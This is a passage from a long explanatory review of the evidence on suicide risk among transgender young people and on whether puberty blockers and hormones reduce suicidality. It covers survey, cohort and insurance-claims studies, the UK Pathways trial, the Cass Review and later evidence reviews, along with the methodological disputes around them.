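|---|---|---|
| Finnish patients | 51 | 2.6 |
| Finnish controls | 12 | 0.6 |
| English clinic patients | 13 | 0.65 |
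| UK teenagers aged 14 to 17 | 2.7 | 0.14 |

At the Finnish rate, about 997 of every 1,000 patients would not die by suicide within five years. The patients' risk is more than four times that of the controls, but that is two additional deaths per 1,000 people. At the English rate, a patient's chance of dying by suicide over the same period is about 1 in 1,500. Both estimates are rough. The uncertainty in the English rate alone gives a range of 0.2 to 1.7 expected deaths per 1,000 patients over five years, and the seven Finnish deaths are consistent with a range of about one to five.

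The suicide rate was four times as high among the Finnish patients as among the English patients, but it was also four times as high among the Finnish controls as among UK teenagers. Most of the gap between the two patient groups therefore probably reflects differences in age and country. The Finnish study followed many people into their twenties, when suicide is more common than in the mid-teens.

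These figures are averages, and risk differs between patients. About 29% of the Finnish patients had no contact with specialist psychiatric services, and their risk was probably well below 2.6 in 1,000. The 26% with more than 100 contacts probably had a risk well above that. The average is the wrong figure to rely on for a young person who has attempted suicide or is talking about it now. That person needs a prompt assessment and support.

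## Studies of whether blockers and hormones lower suicidality

A raised suicide risk is not evidence that treatment would lower it. Most studies that compare treated and untreated young people find less suicidality among the treated, and patients tend to report less of it after starting hormones. Studies that followed young people on puberty blockers have found little change in their mental health. Nobody has completed a randomised trial in under-18s, so the better results could reflect who gets the drugs, what other help they have or the passing of time. A British trial of blockers that could separate these explanations now has approval, but it is far too small to detect an effect on deaths.

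### Surveys of people who wanted the drugs

The newest figures come from the Trevor Project's 2026 survey of LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 24. Among transgender and nonbinary respondents, 15% of those who couldn't get hormones reported a suicide attempt in the past year, compared with 8% of those taking them. Truthout, a left-wing news site, reported the results as evidence that the care "saves lives". The survey drew 16,667 responses, more than 10,000 of them from transgender, nonbinary or genderqueer people, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

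Age is a more likely explanation for the lower rate of suicide attempts among people taking hormones. Only 10% of the transgender and nonbinary respondents aged 13 to 17 were taking hormones, compared with 44% of those aged 18 to 24. If the two age groups were the same size, adults would make up about four-fifths of the people on hormones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18% of the minors and 8% of the adults attempt suicide in a year whether or not they take hormones, and that minors make up 70% of those who can't get them. Then 15% of those who can't get hormones would attempt suicide, compared with about 10% of those taking them, even though the hormones had no effect. Minors also usually need a parent's consent, so those who get hormones are more likely to have supportive parents.

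Age probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Green, DeChants and colleagues (2022) analysed under-18s separately in an earlier Trevor Project survey and adjusted for parental support. Those taking hormones had nearly 40% lower odds of a suicide attempt in the past year than those who wanted hormones but didn't have them. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) A survey taken at one moment can't show that anyone's risk fell, though Truthout calls a result of this size a "reduction" in attempts.

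Jack Turban, an American psychiatrist, and his colleagues used a different survey, of transgender adults in 2015, for two influential papers. In the first, from 2020, they compared 89 adults who had taken puberty blockers with more than 3,000 who had wanted them but never received them. About 75% of those who had taken blockers had seriously considered suicide at some point in their lives, compared with about 90% of those who hadn't. In the second, from 2022, adults who had started hormones at 14 to 17 had about half the odds of suicidal thoughts in the past year, or slightly less, compared with adults who had wanted hormones but never received them.

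Biggs, the sociologist who counted deaths at the English clinic, objected that clinics had been reluctant to give blockers to teenagers with severe psychological problems. Good mental health might therefore have led to treatment, instead of the reverse. According to Jackson, Turban's team adjusted both analyses for family support and income but not for psychiatric diagnoses or psychiatric treatment, so neither analysis can rule this out. Many respondents also seem to have misunderstood the question about blockers. Most of those who said they had taken them gave a starting age of 18 or over, when blockers would no longer have stopped puberty. Turban's team left these people out, but some of the remaining 89 may have made the same mistake.

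### Patients before and after treatment

Clinic cohorts compare each patient's later answers with their earlier ones, which avoids comparing different people. The largest American project of this kind is the Trans Youth Care study. Its protocol, *Impact of Early Medical Treatment for Transgender Youth*, describes one group starting blockers and another starting hormones, with no untreated group for either.

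Diane Chen and colleagues followed the hormone group, 315 patients aged 12 to 20, for two years and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2023. Patients became more satisfied with their lives and with how well their appearance matched their gender. Depression scores fell by an average of 1.3 points a year on a 63-point scale, a small change. Chen's team listed suicidal thoughts as an adverse event in 11 patients but didn't track such thoughts over time, so the study is better evidence about mood than about suicidality.

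Two of the 315 patients died by suicide, as Lucas (2026) also reports in *NIH-Funded Study Finds Puberty Blockers Failed to Improve Youth Mental Health*. Over at most 630 patient-years, that is an annual rate of about 317 per 100,000, six times the rate among the Finnish patients. But with only two deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 1,150 per 100,000, which includes the Finnish rate. The study can't show whether hormones raised the risk, lowered it or made no difference. It does show that starting hormones doesn't remove the risk, so patients need continuing mental health care.

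Lucas, who writes for the conservative Daily Signal, says the project's final report showed no improvement in mental health among young people taking blockers and hormones. But Chen's team published results from the same project that showed improvements among those taking hormones. Lucas's story is based on a document obtained by a campaigning group, and we can't tell from it which account is right.

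Luke Allen's team measured suicidality directly in a larger group of patients receiving hormones, following 432 patients aged 12 to 20 for about 679 days. According to The Advocate's *Transgender youth who receive hormone therapy are less suicidal*, suicidality fell significantly whatever the patients' sex, age or length of treatment. The researchers described the results as evidence of "the mental health benefits of timely access" to hormones.

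They used the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, a short set of yes-or-no questions that hospitals use to find patients who need a fuller assessment. In the standard version, a single yes triggers that assessment, but the team turned the answers into a continuous score. In a letter to the Journal of Pediatrics, Jorgensen called that score "an unvalidated endpoint", meaning that nobody had shown it to measure how suicidal a person is. Allen, Dodd and colleagues (2026) responded in the same journal in *Reply*. The objection is serious because a yes about a passing wish is very different from a yes about a current plan, yet a sum counts them equally. But it casts more doubt on the size of the improvement than on its direction. The share of patients with any yes before and after treatment would be easier to interpret.

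A better outcome measure would not solve a harder problem, which is that distressed people often improve without treatment. Suppose each teenager in a group has suicidal thoughts in three months of every year, with or without treatment. On a random date, 25% of them would have such thoughts. If families tend to seek help during bad spells, the share might be 40% at the first appointment. Two years later it would be about 25%, a drop of more than a third that treatment did not cause.

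Patients at these clinics also often have psychotherapy or family support while they take the drugs. Costa and colleagues (2015) studied 201 teenagers at the English clinic. All of them had psychological support, and about half also took blockers. Both groups were functioning better after 18 months, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. The study measured general functioning, not suicidality, but it shows why a clinic can't credit all of a patient's improvement to the drug.

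Researchers can also miss the patients who did badly. In a survey about satisfaction with hormones, 376 current or former patients of one clinic finished the questionnaire, but nearly 300 others who had agreed to take part did not finish it. In *Most trans people who started hormones as teens*, Rummler quotes Kinnon MacKinnon, a social scientist not involved in the study, as saying that people who stop treatment or regret it may feel ashamed and avoid the clinic. Others may stay away because they are well and busy. Unless researchers trace both groups, the average describes only the patients who took part.

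The evidence for blockers is less favourable than the evidence for hormones. *Mental and Emotional Health of Youth after 24 months* (Olson-Kennedy, Durazo-Arvizu and colleagues, 2025) covers the other half of the Trans Youth Care project. According to the journalist Benjamin Ryan, in *Long-Awaited Puberty Blockers Study Is Out In Pre-Print*, the mental health of nearly 100 minors was fairly good when they started blockers and stayed about the same. A small UK cohort also showed no significant psychological benefit, and a possible increase in self-harm, according to the scoping review *Psychosocial and mental health outcomes associated with gender-affirming interventions among transgender youth*.

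Olson-Kennedy's team suggested that blockers had prevented a decline. This is plausible because distress often grows as puberty advances, as noted in *Psychological and Physical Health Outcomes Associated with Gender-Affirming Medical Care* (Croteau, Gelech and colleagues, 2025), a review that opposes restrictions on treatment. *Notable Publications in Gender Medicine, June 2025* (SEGM, 2025), from a group critical of youth transition, objects that the study had no untreated patients for comparison. That objection is right, but for the same reason the flat result doesn't prove that blockers failed.

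Ryan also cites a New York Times report that Olson-Kennedy held back the findings for political reasons. If researchers publish good results promptly and delay disappointing ones, a reader who counts favourable studies will overestimate the benefit.

### Treated and untreated patients

An untreated group can show what happens to young people without the drugs, provided that they are similar to those who are treated. Researchers have tried this in several ways. Anna van der Miesen and colleagues (2020) studied patients at the Amsterdam clinic. Tordoff, Wanta and colleagues (2022) followed patients in Seattle for *Mental Health Outcomes in Transgender and Nonbinary Youths Receiving Gender-Affirming Care*. Clair Kronk and colleagues used American insurance claims for *Mental Health of Youths Who Use Puberty Blockers*, published in JAMA Network Open in July 2026. Baranwal (2026) summarised that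 study in *Puberty Blockers May Help Reduce Mental Health Disparities in Transgender Youth*.

| Study | Treated group | Untreated group | Result for suicidality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Miesen and colleagues | 178 teenagers on blockers | 272 newly referred teenagers | Less self-harm and suicidality in the treated group |
| Tordoff and colleagues | 69 who started blockers or hormones | 35 who did not | 73% lower odds over 12 months |
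| Kronk and colleagues | 1,260 transgender young people prescribed blockers | 40,212 who were not | 80% lower odds of a recorded diagnosis |

The main difficulty is selection into treatment. Under the Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline, doctors should address psychological and social problems first, so that a patient is stable enough to start. This is sensible care, but it leaves more of the unstable patients untreated, which can make treatment look more effective than it is. Family support, money and insurance also affect who gets treated, and each may protect mental health on its own. If the most distressed patients push hardest for treatment, selection has the opposite effect and makes treatment look less effective.

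In Amsterdam, Van der Miesen's team found that teenagers on blockers had fewer emotional and behavioural problems than those just arriving at the clinic, and about as many as other Dutch teenagers, or fewer. The treated teenagers and the new arrivals were different people, and the clinic had already assessed the treated group and judged them suitable for blockers, so the treatment may not explain the difference between the two groups.

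That step could produce a difference by itself. Suppose 30 of every 100 new arrivals have suicidal thoughts, and the clinic postpones treatment for the 20 who are most troubled, 14 of whom have such thoughts. Among the 80 it accepts, 16 have them, so the rate drops from 30% to 20% before anyone takes a drug. The researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity, education and the parents' marital status, but Jackson notes that they didn't adjust for psychiatric diagnoses or treatment.

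Tordoff and colleagues recruited 104 patients aged 13 to 20 in Seattle and surveyed them again after three, six and 12 months. The group included 63 transmasculine and 27 transfeminine patients, according to the AMA's *Understanding the short-term impact of gender-affirming care*. The outcome was whether patients had recently had thoughts of suicide or self-harm. This was the only one of the 23 studies in Jackson's review to adjust for all of psychiatric illness or mood, psychiatric treatment and substance use. It also accounted for conflict with parents.

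The result is often misquoted. The 73% figure compares treated patients with untreated ones, but Truthout describes it as "a 73 percent drop in suicidality" among those who began treatment. It is also a difference in odds, which overstates the difference in risk when an outcome is common. If 50% of untreated patients have suicidal thoughts, their odds are 1 to 1. Odds 73% lower are 0.27 to 1, which is a risk of 21%, or 58% lower than the risk for untreated patients. That would still be a large benefit if treatment caused it.

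Singal pointed out in *Researchers Found Puberty Blockers And Hormones Didn’t Improve Trans Kids’ Mental Health* that the treated patients' rates of depression and suicidal thoughts stayed roughly level, and the gap opened because the untreated patients' rates rose. A treatment that stops people getting worse is still worth having. The more serious problem is that about 28 of the 35 untreated patients had dropped out by the 12-month survey, compared with 12 of the 69 treated ones. The untreated patients who felt better may have had no reason to keep answering a gender clinic's questionnaires. If so, the results from the few who remained would make going without treatment look worse than it was.

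Tordoff and colleagues had an answer to the charge of confounding, though not to the one about dropouts. They calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to account for their result. The method, known as the E-value, starts from *R*, the number of times higher the risk appears to be without treatment. To explain the difference fully, a hidden factor would have to be linked both to treatment and to suicidality by a risk ratio of at least

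*R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

For the Seattle result, *R* is about 1.9 and the answer is about 3.25. The hidden factor would have to be more than three times as common in one treatment group as in the other, and would also have to more than triple the risk of suicidal thoughts. Few single factors would be that strong, since the researchers had already adjusted for depression at the start. But the calculation assumes that the study kept track of its patients, and the study lost track of most of the untreated ones.

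Kronk and colleagues searched the insurance claims of 231,783 people aged 10 to 17 from 2016 to 2025. They used diagnosis codes to identify 41,472 as transgender, 3% of whom had a prescription for blockers. Compared with transgender young people who didn't have blockers, those who did had an adjusted odds ratio of 0.20 for a diagnosis of suicidal thoughts or behaviour and 0.52 for mood disorders such as depression. Transgender young people had 12.21 times the odds of a suicidality diagnosis that other young people had, and 4.42 times the odds of a mood disorder.

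The study's size is an advantage, since few of the usual criticisms of small clinic samples apply. The researchers adjusted for demographic and economic differences, insurance, region and state policy. Blockers were associated with fewer suicidality diagnoses among the transgender patients but not among children who took them for early puberty. If suicidality diagnoses are fairly uncommon, so that odds and risks are similar, an odds ratio of 0.20 gives *R* = 5 and an E-value of about 9.5. Explaining away the association would then take an extremely strong hidden factor, or several acting together.

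Several factors other than the drugs could explain the difference. The Davis Vanguard, a California news site, quotes the researchers as saying they "could not adjust for factors like psychosocial support". Blockers are useful mainly in early puberty, so those who got them needed parents who recognised the problem early, agreed to treatment and could find a specialist. Olson-Kennedy's patients were in fairly good mental health before they took blockers. If Kronk's patients were similar, they would have had fewer diagnoses than other transgender young people even if the drugs had no effect.

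The way people enter the data can also skew the results. A doctor may first record gender dysphoria while assessing a teenager who is in hospital with suicidal thoughts. That teenager joins the untreated transgender group because of the crisis, which raises the group's rate of suicidality. A separate problem arises if a clinic decides against blockers because a 13-year-old has become suicidal. The case then counts in favour of blockers unless researchers exclude diagnoses made before the treatment decision. The E-value doesn't account for either problem.

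Diagnosis codes also miss many young people with suicidal thoughts, because a code appears only if the patient tells a clinician and the clinician enters it on a bill. In CDC's survey, more than half of transgender high school students had seriously considered suicide within a year, and many of them probably told no doctor. If the codes missed the same proportion in both groups, the ratio would change little. But if 30% of each group had suicidal thoughts, and doctors recorded them for one in three of those untreated patients and one in six of the treated ones, the records would show 10% and 5%. The treated group's rate would look half as high even though the true rates were equal. The error could equally go in the other direction, because patients on blockers see specialists who may ask about suicide more often.

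Kronk and colleagues rightly caution that their data show only associations. An effect of 80% would also be surprising because little changed in the groups followed while on blockers, though patients who start out well have little room to improve. The study makes it harder to argue that blockers greatly increase suicidality, but it is only weak evidence of a benefit and provides no evidence about deaths.

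### Randomised trials and Pathways

Nolan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 64 Australian adults who wanted testosterone either to start at once or to wait three months, the usual wait at the clinics. Random assignment meant that the participants' own choices did not determine who started first. Among those who had suicidal thoughts at the outset, 11 (52%) of the people who started immediately no longer had them after three months, compared with one (5%) of those who waited. This is the best evidence that a gender-affirming drug can ease suicidal thoughts. But the trial was small and short, and everyone knew which group they were in, so relief at starting and disappointment at waiting may account for some of the difference. The participants were adults, and the result may not apply to a 14-year-old.

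There is nothing comparable for minors. Angelus News' *New England Journal of Medicine publishes article against gender interventions for minors* quotes Kathleen McDeavitt, a psychiatrist who took part in the HHS review, as saying that nobody has run a randomised trial of medical transition in young people. The UK's Pathways trial, led by King's College London, is meant to fill part of that gap by recruiting about 226 young people under 16 and randomly assigning them to start blockers immediately or after 12 months.

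According to *NHS puberty blocker study sets minimum ages for trans young people* (Sugg, 2026), the study's participants will complete more than 13 hours of assessments and about 50 forms, some with questions about trauma and suicide. Researchers will track their mental health, quality of life, bone density and cognitive development.

The PATHWAYS trial launched in November 2025, but the Department of Health and Social Care's *PATHWAYS clinical trial paused following new MHRA advice* announced a halt in February 2026, before anyone had joined. The MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, was worried about long-term biological harm and wanted to begin with patients aged 14 and over. The two sides later agreed on minimum ages of 11 for those registered female at birth and 12 for those registered male, according to LBC's *Children as young as 11 to be given puberty blockers*. The new protocol also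 has clearer rules for stopping treatment if problems arise with bone health, cognition or vaginal bleeding, according to the MHRA's *Update on the PATHWAYS clinical trial*.

The High Court rejected a challenge to the trial's approval on 31 July 2026 (Wetherill, 2026, *Puberty blockers trial can go ahead as court throws out challenge*). The claimants were a parents' group, a therapist and Keira Bell, who regrets her own transition. Bell said they would consider an appeal. The researchers had agreed not to recruit before 1 August and have been free to begin since then, but no first participant appears to have been announced.

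People on both sides think the trial is unethical. Bayswater Support Group, a parents' group, argues that researchers shouldn't experiment on vulnerable children to find out whether a benefit exists. The World Professional Association for Transgender Health and its European and American counterparts object to making eligible patients wait. GCN's *Northern Ireland to join UK's puberty blockers clinical trial* reports that they also say families may feel forced to take part, since the trial is the main route to the drugs. Their concern about pressure is strong, because consent means less when refusing to join also means going without the drugs. Their objection to waiting assumes that blockers help, which the trial is supposed to test.

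Hilary Cass defends the trial partly because young people are already taking drugs without supervision. According to Gender Clinic News' *Blockers on trial*, she says up to 20% of patients at the new NHS clinics admit to using medication from elsewhere, including substitutes for blockers. That is a reason to offer supervised treatment, but if some patients in the delayed group obtain drugs privately, the two groups will become more alike and any effect of blockers will look smaller.

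### What 226 participants can show

With 113 people in each group, Pathways should be able to detect a moderate difference in average distress, about 0.37 of a standard deviation, if few drop out. Detecting effects on rarer outcomes takes many more people. The table shows how many participants a one-year trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting each effect. The rates of suicidal thoughts and attempts are invented, and the rate of deaths comes from the Finnish patients.

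| Outcome within a year | Rate without blockers | Rate if blockers helped | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 40% | 23% | About 226 |
| Suicide attempts | 10% | 5% | About 870 |
| Suicide deaths | 0.051% | 0.026% | About 170,000 |

Pathways could therefore detect a large change in suicidal thoughts. It would probably miss a fall from 40% to 35%, which would still matter to the young people concerned, and it could easily miss a halving of suicide attempts. Since participants will know when they are taking blockers, hope or disappointment may explain part of any difference in reported distress. The trial tests a 12-month delay, so it can't show what happens to young people who never get blockers, and it doesn't test hormones.

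At the English clinic's suicide rate, 0.03 suicides would be expected among 226 people in the year when the groups differ. At the Finnish rate, 0.12 would be expected. So even if blockers had no effect, there is an 89% to 97% chance that nobody in either group would die by suicide that year. Pathways would need to be about 750 times larger to have a good chance of detecting a halving of the Finnish rate. An absence of suicides in the trial won't show that blockers prevent suicide, and a single suicide in either group wouldn't show that blockers, or the wait for them, caused it.

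## What the Cass Review and other evidence reviews concluded about suicide

Hilary Cass found no evidence that gender-affirming treatment reduces suicide deaths. The studies behind her report could hardly have provided any, because those that covered suicidality measured thoughts, attempts and self-harm. People often quote the line from her report that Justice Alito read to the Supreme Court as proof that treatment doesn't prevent suicide, but her claim was narrower. Later reviewers in Canada, the United States and Australia have been about as uncertain. The health bodies that use such reviews still disagree about whether young people should have the drugs, mainly because they disagree about what to do when the evidence is uncertain.

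### How the York team chose and scored studies

NHS England commissioned the Cass Review in 2020, as it explains in *Children and young people’s gender services*. For the evidence on drugs, Cass relied on systematic reviews by researchers at the University of York. In a systematic review, researchers set rules in advance for which studies count, search for all of them and judge how well each one was done. *Interventions to suppress puberty in adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (Taylor, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) covered puberty blockers, and *Masculinising and feminising hormone interventions for adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (2024), by the same team, covered hormones.

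One search, last updated in April 2022, covered the whole series and returned 28,147 records. The team read 3,181 papers in full and found 50 studies of blockers and 53 of hormones. The two sets overlap because 29 of the blocker studies also reported results for hormones.

Two reviewers scored each study on a modified version of the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a checklist that covers how researchers selected participants, how well they measured outcomes and how comparable the groups were. A cohort study with a comparison group could earn up to nine points, and most other designs up to eight. Studies counted as low quality if they earned half the available points or fewer, high if they earned more than 75%, and moderate otherwise. The team excluded low-quality studies from its summary of the results.

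| | Blockers | Hormones |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate quality | 25 | 33 |
| Low quality, left out of the summary | 24 | 19 |
| Studies in the summary that measured suicidality or self-harm | 2 | 4 |

"Moderate quality" on this scale is not the same as "moderate certainty" under GRADE. The York team dropped some questions for studies that had no comparison group, so a study could score fairly well without including any untreated patients. Of the 33 moderate-quality hormone studies, 23 followed a single group of patients before and after treatment. Such a study can be carefully run and still provide little evidence about whether the drug caused the change.

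Both campaigners and researchers confuse ratings of study quality with ratings of the certainty of evidence. For example, *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents*, from South Africa, states that the York team rated all its hormone evidence as low or very low certainty. The team rated the quality of individual studies, and rated most of the hormone studies as moderate.

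### What the studies found on suicidality

Only two of the puberty blocker studies in the summary measured suicidality or self-harm, and their results differed. The Amsterdam comparison, the only blocker study that the York team rated as high quality, found better results among patients on blockers. A small British study that followed patients on blockers found no change. Taylor and colleagues decided they could draw no conclusions about the effect of blockers on mental health.

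The results for hormones were somewhat better. Suicidality or self-harm fell in two studies that followed patients before and after they started hormones. One of these, from Finland, counted how many patients needed specialist psychiatric treatment for it. Two other studies compared treated and untreated young people at a single point in time. The Trevor Project survey analysed by Green and colleagues found less suicidality among those taking hormones, while a study of patients registered female at birth found no difference.

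Taylor and colleagues concluded that hormones may improve psychological health in the short term and called for better research. Follow-up was typically about 12 months. Most of the hormone studies also included patients who had taken puberty blockers, which made it hard to tell what hormones did on their own.

None of these results is a count of deaths.

### What Cass wrote about suicide deaths

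In the sentence that Alito shortened, Cass wrote that "there is no evidence that gender-affirmative treatments reduce" the raised rate of suicide deaths among trans people. On the suggestion that hormones lower the raised risk of death by suicide, she wrote that "the evidence found did not support this conclusion". *‘Remarkably Weak Evidence’*, an article in the conservative Christian outlet The Washington Stand, quotes both passages.

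Cass said the systematic review did not support the claim that treatment prevents suicide, which is different from saying that research shows the claim is false. To show that, researchers would need to follow large groups of similar treated and untreated patients and find that suicide was about equally common in both. The York team found no such study. Some readers confuse the two conclusions. For example, *Dispelling the suicide myth*, by the British campaign group Sex Matters, quotes Cass's statement and then calls the claim "false".

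The text supports a more modest reading, that treatment may prevent suicide but research has not shown that it does.

Others take Cass to mean that nobody knows whether treatment affects suicide risk. That reading is fair for suicide deaths, but it slightly understates the evidence on suicidal thoughts and self-harm after hormones, where the York team found weak signs of improvement. In an editorial for the Royal College of Psychiatrists, Cass (2024) called the review "a report about uncertainty". The Cass Review's *Final Report* (2024) page likewise describes the evidence on blockers as weak and says hormones for under-18s present "many unknowns".

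Cass's link between these deaths and mental illness or "other complex psychosocial factors" is harder to defend. Part of her information came from the NHS trust that ran the English clinic. The trust described the patients who died by suicide between 2018 and 2023 as having multiple conditions or complex backgrounds, according to a paragraph of the report reproduced in Wonkette's *That UK Report On Healthcare For Trans Kids Just Gets Eviler*. That description can't show whether gender dysphoria also contributed, because it doesn't compare them with other patients.

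GenderGP, a private provider of these treatments, objects in its *Response to the Cass Review* that Cass minimised the role of untreated dysphoria. The objection is reasonable, since dysphoria may itself lead to depression, but it doesn't establish that blockers or hormones would have prevented any of the deaths.

According to the same paragraph, the trust had noticed that suicidality rose when patients moved between services, for example from child to adult care. Both sides tend to ignore this, but a clinic can plan for those moves whether or not it prescribes anything.

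### The argument over excluded studies

Soon after the report came out, campaigners claimed that Cass had rejected 98% of the research. QueerAF, a British LGBTQ+ publication, argued in *Cass Review deemed 98% of gender-affirming hormone studies too low-quality* that the excluded studies showed that treatment lowers the risk of suicidal thoughts, suicide and self-harm.

The 98% figure is wrong because it counts every study below "high quality" as rejected. Full Fact's *It’s misleading to say 100 studies were not included* explains that the York team also used the moderate-quality studies. With the two high-quality ones, these make up 60 of the 103 entries. Critics also assumed that studies had been marked down because patients knew which treatment they were getting. Cass replied on a BBC radio programme that this was not the only consideration, and gave acupuncture as an example of a treatment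 that researchers can study well even though patients know they are having it.

On suicidality, though, the complaint has some substance. The York team rated both of Jack Turban's survey papers as low quality, and the Seattle study by Tordoff and colleagues is missing from both summaries of mental health results. All three found less suicidality among treated people, so leaving them out made the evidence look less favourable to treatment than the whole literature.

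Adding these papers back would have made the overall findings more favourable but not much more certain, because confounding or dropouts could account for their results. None of them compared suicide deaths between treated and untreated patients.

Two longer critiques concern the York team's methods. In July 2024, Meredithe McNamara and colleagues, including several doctors who provide this treatment, published *An Evidence-Based Critique of "The Cass Review"* through Yale Law School. They objected that the York team had not used GRADE and that Cass used terms such as "weak evidence" without a fixed meaning. In *Critically appraising the Cass Report*, Noone and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist for systematic reviews and judged all the York reviews to be at high risk of bias. Their reasons included unexplained departures from the registered plan, ambiguous rules for including studies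 and an inadequate search. They also accused Cass of a double standard for relying on new surveys and records research that also had flaws.

Defenders of the Cass Review have published replies to its critics. Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued, in the journal that published the York reviews, that McNamara's group had misunderstood the review's purpose and had written with American lawsuits in mind. McDeavitt, Cohn and Levine (2025) compared several critiques with the report and concluded that many of the critiques' claims were inaccurate.

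Readers don't need to settle every dispute about the York team's procedures to check whether it missed strong evidence that treatment prevents suicide, because another team using different methods should have found that evidence. A group at McMaster University in Canada, which used GRADE where the York team had not, searched for studies of blockers up to September 2023 and found no strong evidence that they prevent suicide.

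### Whether Cass asked too much of the evidence

In *Cass Review does not guide care for trans young people* (Moore, Rayner and colleagues, Medical Journal of Australia, 2025), sixteen Australian and New Zealand clinicians and researchers make a broader case against the report. They argue that much of medicine rests on evidence no stronger than the evidence for gender-affirming treatment, and that regulators rarely withhold other treatments for that reason. McNamara's group made the same argument about care for children in particular.

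The York team found only ten studies of psychological and social support for young people with gender dysphoria. Nine were low quality, and the tenth, rated moderate, had only eight trans participants. Cass nevertheless recommended more psychological support while restricting the drugs. Moore and colleagues argue that if weak evidence is a reason to withhold blockers, it should count against therapy as well.

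The usual answer is that a treatment needs stronger evidence when it could do more harm. Talking therapy that doesn't work wastes time and may delay something better, while hormones that don't work may leave a young person with permanent bodily changes and reduced fertility. It is therefore consistent to demand stronger evidence for hormones than for talking therapy. Doctors who accept weak evidence elsewhere usually do so because the treatment is low-risk, the illness is very dangerous, or they have nothing better to offer.

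For suicidality, the comparison is less even than the ten studies suggest. Researchers have tested therapy for suicidal teenagers in randomised trials, though not specifically in those with gender dysphoria. *Efficacy of Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Adolescents at High Risk for Suicide* (McCauley et al., 2018) compared dialectical behavior therapy, a structured therapy that teaches people to manage intense emotions, with supportive therapy in 173 American teenagers. After six months, those who had the structured therapy had about 70% lower odds of a suicide attempt, though the advantage was less clear at 12 months. This is still better evidence about preventing attempts than exists for blockers or hormones in this age group.

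But therapy for suicidality doesn't provide everything patients want from the drugs, and withholding the drugs has its own harms. Moore and colleagues argue that Cass never evaluated those harms and disregarded studies in which young people who wanted treatment but couldn't get it had worse mental health.

The York team did include at least one such comparison, the Trevor Project survey. A study that compares treated and untreated patients measures both the benefit of treatment and the harm of withholding it. If hormones prevent suicidal thoughts in 5 of every 100 patients, withholding them leaves 5 more patients in every 100 with such thoughts. This harm is therefore as uncertain as the benefit. Moore and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that nobody assessed how the proposed restrictions would affect patients. A restriction might cause distress beyond the effects of losing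 the drug.

They also argue that Cass judged blockers by the wrong outcome. In their view, blockers are mainly meant to prevent unwanted physical changes, and any improvement in mental health is secondary, so a study in which mental health stays the same doesn't show that blockers failed. That is a coherent reason to offer blockers, but it weakens the suicide argument, because a doctor can't easily say both that blockers are not mainly meant to improve mental health and that a child needs them to stay alive.

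### Reviews published since the Cass Review

*Puberty blockers for gender dysphoria in youth* (2025), by a team at McMaster University in Canada, covers studies that compared treated and untreated patients and studies that followed one group over time. The researchers rated the evidence on dysphoria, depression and general functioning as very low certainty. Their companion review of hormones included 24 studies of people under 26. They rated most of that evidence as very low certainty and said they could not rule out either benefit or harm.

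The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), a group critical of youth transition, commissioned both reviews. Its role is a reason to check them closely, but their ratings follow from the usual GRADE rules for observational studies. Reviewers sympathetic to treatment have reached similar conclusions about suicide deaths.

Reviewers for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) assessed existing systematic reviews instead of grading individual studies from scratch. To qualify, a review needed a defined question, eligibility rules set in advance, an adequate search, a check on the validity of the studies and a systematic summary of the results (HHS, 2026, appendix). The reviewers screened papers independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They rated the evidence on psychological outcomes as very low quality.

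HHS released the final version in November 2025 with peer reviewers' comments. The American Psychiatric Association objected that HHS had not explained its methods clearly enough for readers to take the findings at face value. The report's authors rejected the criticism in a published reply. The appendix supports their reply on how they collected systematic reviews, because it sets out the selection rules in some detail.

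HHS (2025) also discusses suicide in a chapter that comes before the formal evidence review and isn't covered by those rules. The chapter is about why some countries turned away from these treatments, and it gives "more appropriate understanding of suicide" as one of the reasons. This discussion is better treated as an argument about the evidence than as a graded finding.

In its March 2026 hormone reviews, NHS England asked narrower questions than the York team did. For example, the reviewers compared oestrogen combined with blockers to psychological support, social transition (changes such as a new name or clothes) or no intervention (NHS England, 2026). For oestrogen alone, they also looked for groups of patients who might benefit more than others.

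NHS England's review of testosterone alone applied the disputed rule excluding patients who had already taken blockers. The rule addresses the York team's concern about separating the effects of the two treatments, but it discards much of the research. Ruth Pearce's *Open letter to NHS Director for Specialised Services* counts at least 38 studies that the NHS reviewers excluded for this reason alone, and contrasts them with the 34 hormone studies that the York team rated as moderate or high quality.

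Australia's NHMRC made an interim finding that puberty blockers may reduce suicidality but that the evidence is very uncertain. This is close to the York team's view that nobody could draw a conclusion. Whether readers notice the possible benefit or the uncertainty will probably depend on whether they are hopeful or sceptical.

### From similar evidence to opposite policies

| Body | Assessment of the evidence | Position on treatment for under-18s |
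|---|---|---|
| Cass Review | No evidence of fewer suicide deaths; weak evidence on mental health | Blockers only in research; hormones from 16 with "extreme caution" |
| NHS England | Weak evidence of benefit for two hormone treatments; none found for eight other combinations | Proposes to end routine hormone treatment |
| HHS | Very low quality for psychological outcomes | Favours psychotherapy |
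| McMaster team | Very low certainty for blockers and mostly very low for hormones | No recommendation |
| NHMRC | Blockers may reduce suicidality, but very uncertain | Doctors may consider blockers; advice on hormones to follow |

Cass would have kept hormones available from 16 in carefully chosen cases, but NHS England now proposes to stop offering them routinely before 18. NHS England reviewed the evidence using narrower questions and decided that what was left was too weak to support a routine service. It was not responding to a new study showing that hormones cause suicides.

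GRADE separates rating the evidence from deciding what to recommend. After rating the certainty of the evidence, a panel weighs benefits against harms and considers what patients value, as well as factors such as cost and fairness. A strong recommendation for a treatment means that nearly all well-informed patients would want it. Panels with only low-certainty evidence are usually supposed to make conditional recommendations, as NHMRC did.

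A panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence in a few exceptional situations, such as when the patient's life is in danger. The usual example is bleeding in the brain of someone who takes blood thinners. Many such patients die, and doctors can't wait for a perfect trial before they try to stop the bleeding. If gender dysphoria were comparably dangerous without treatment, weak evidence for blockers or hormones would be enough for a strong recommendation, which helps explain why the suicide argument is so influential.

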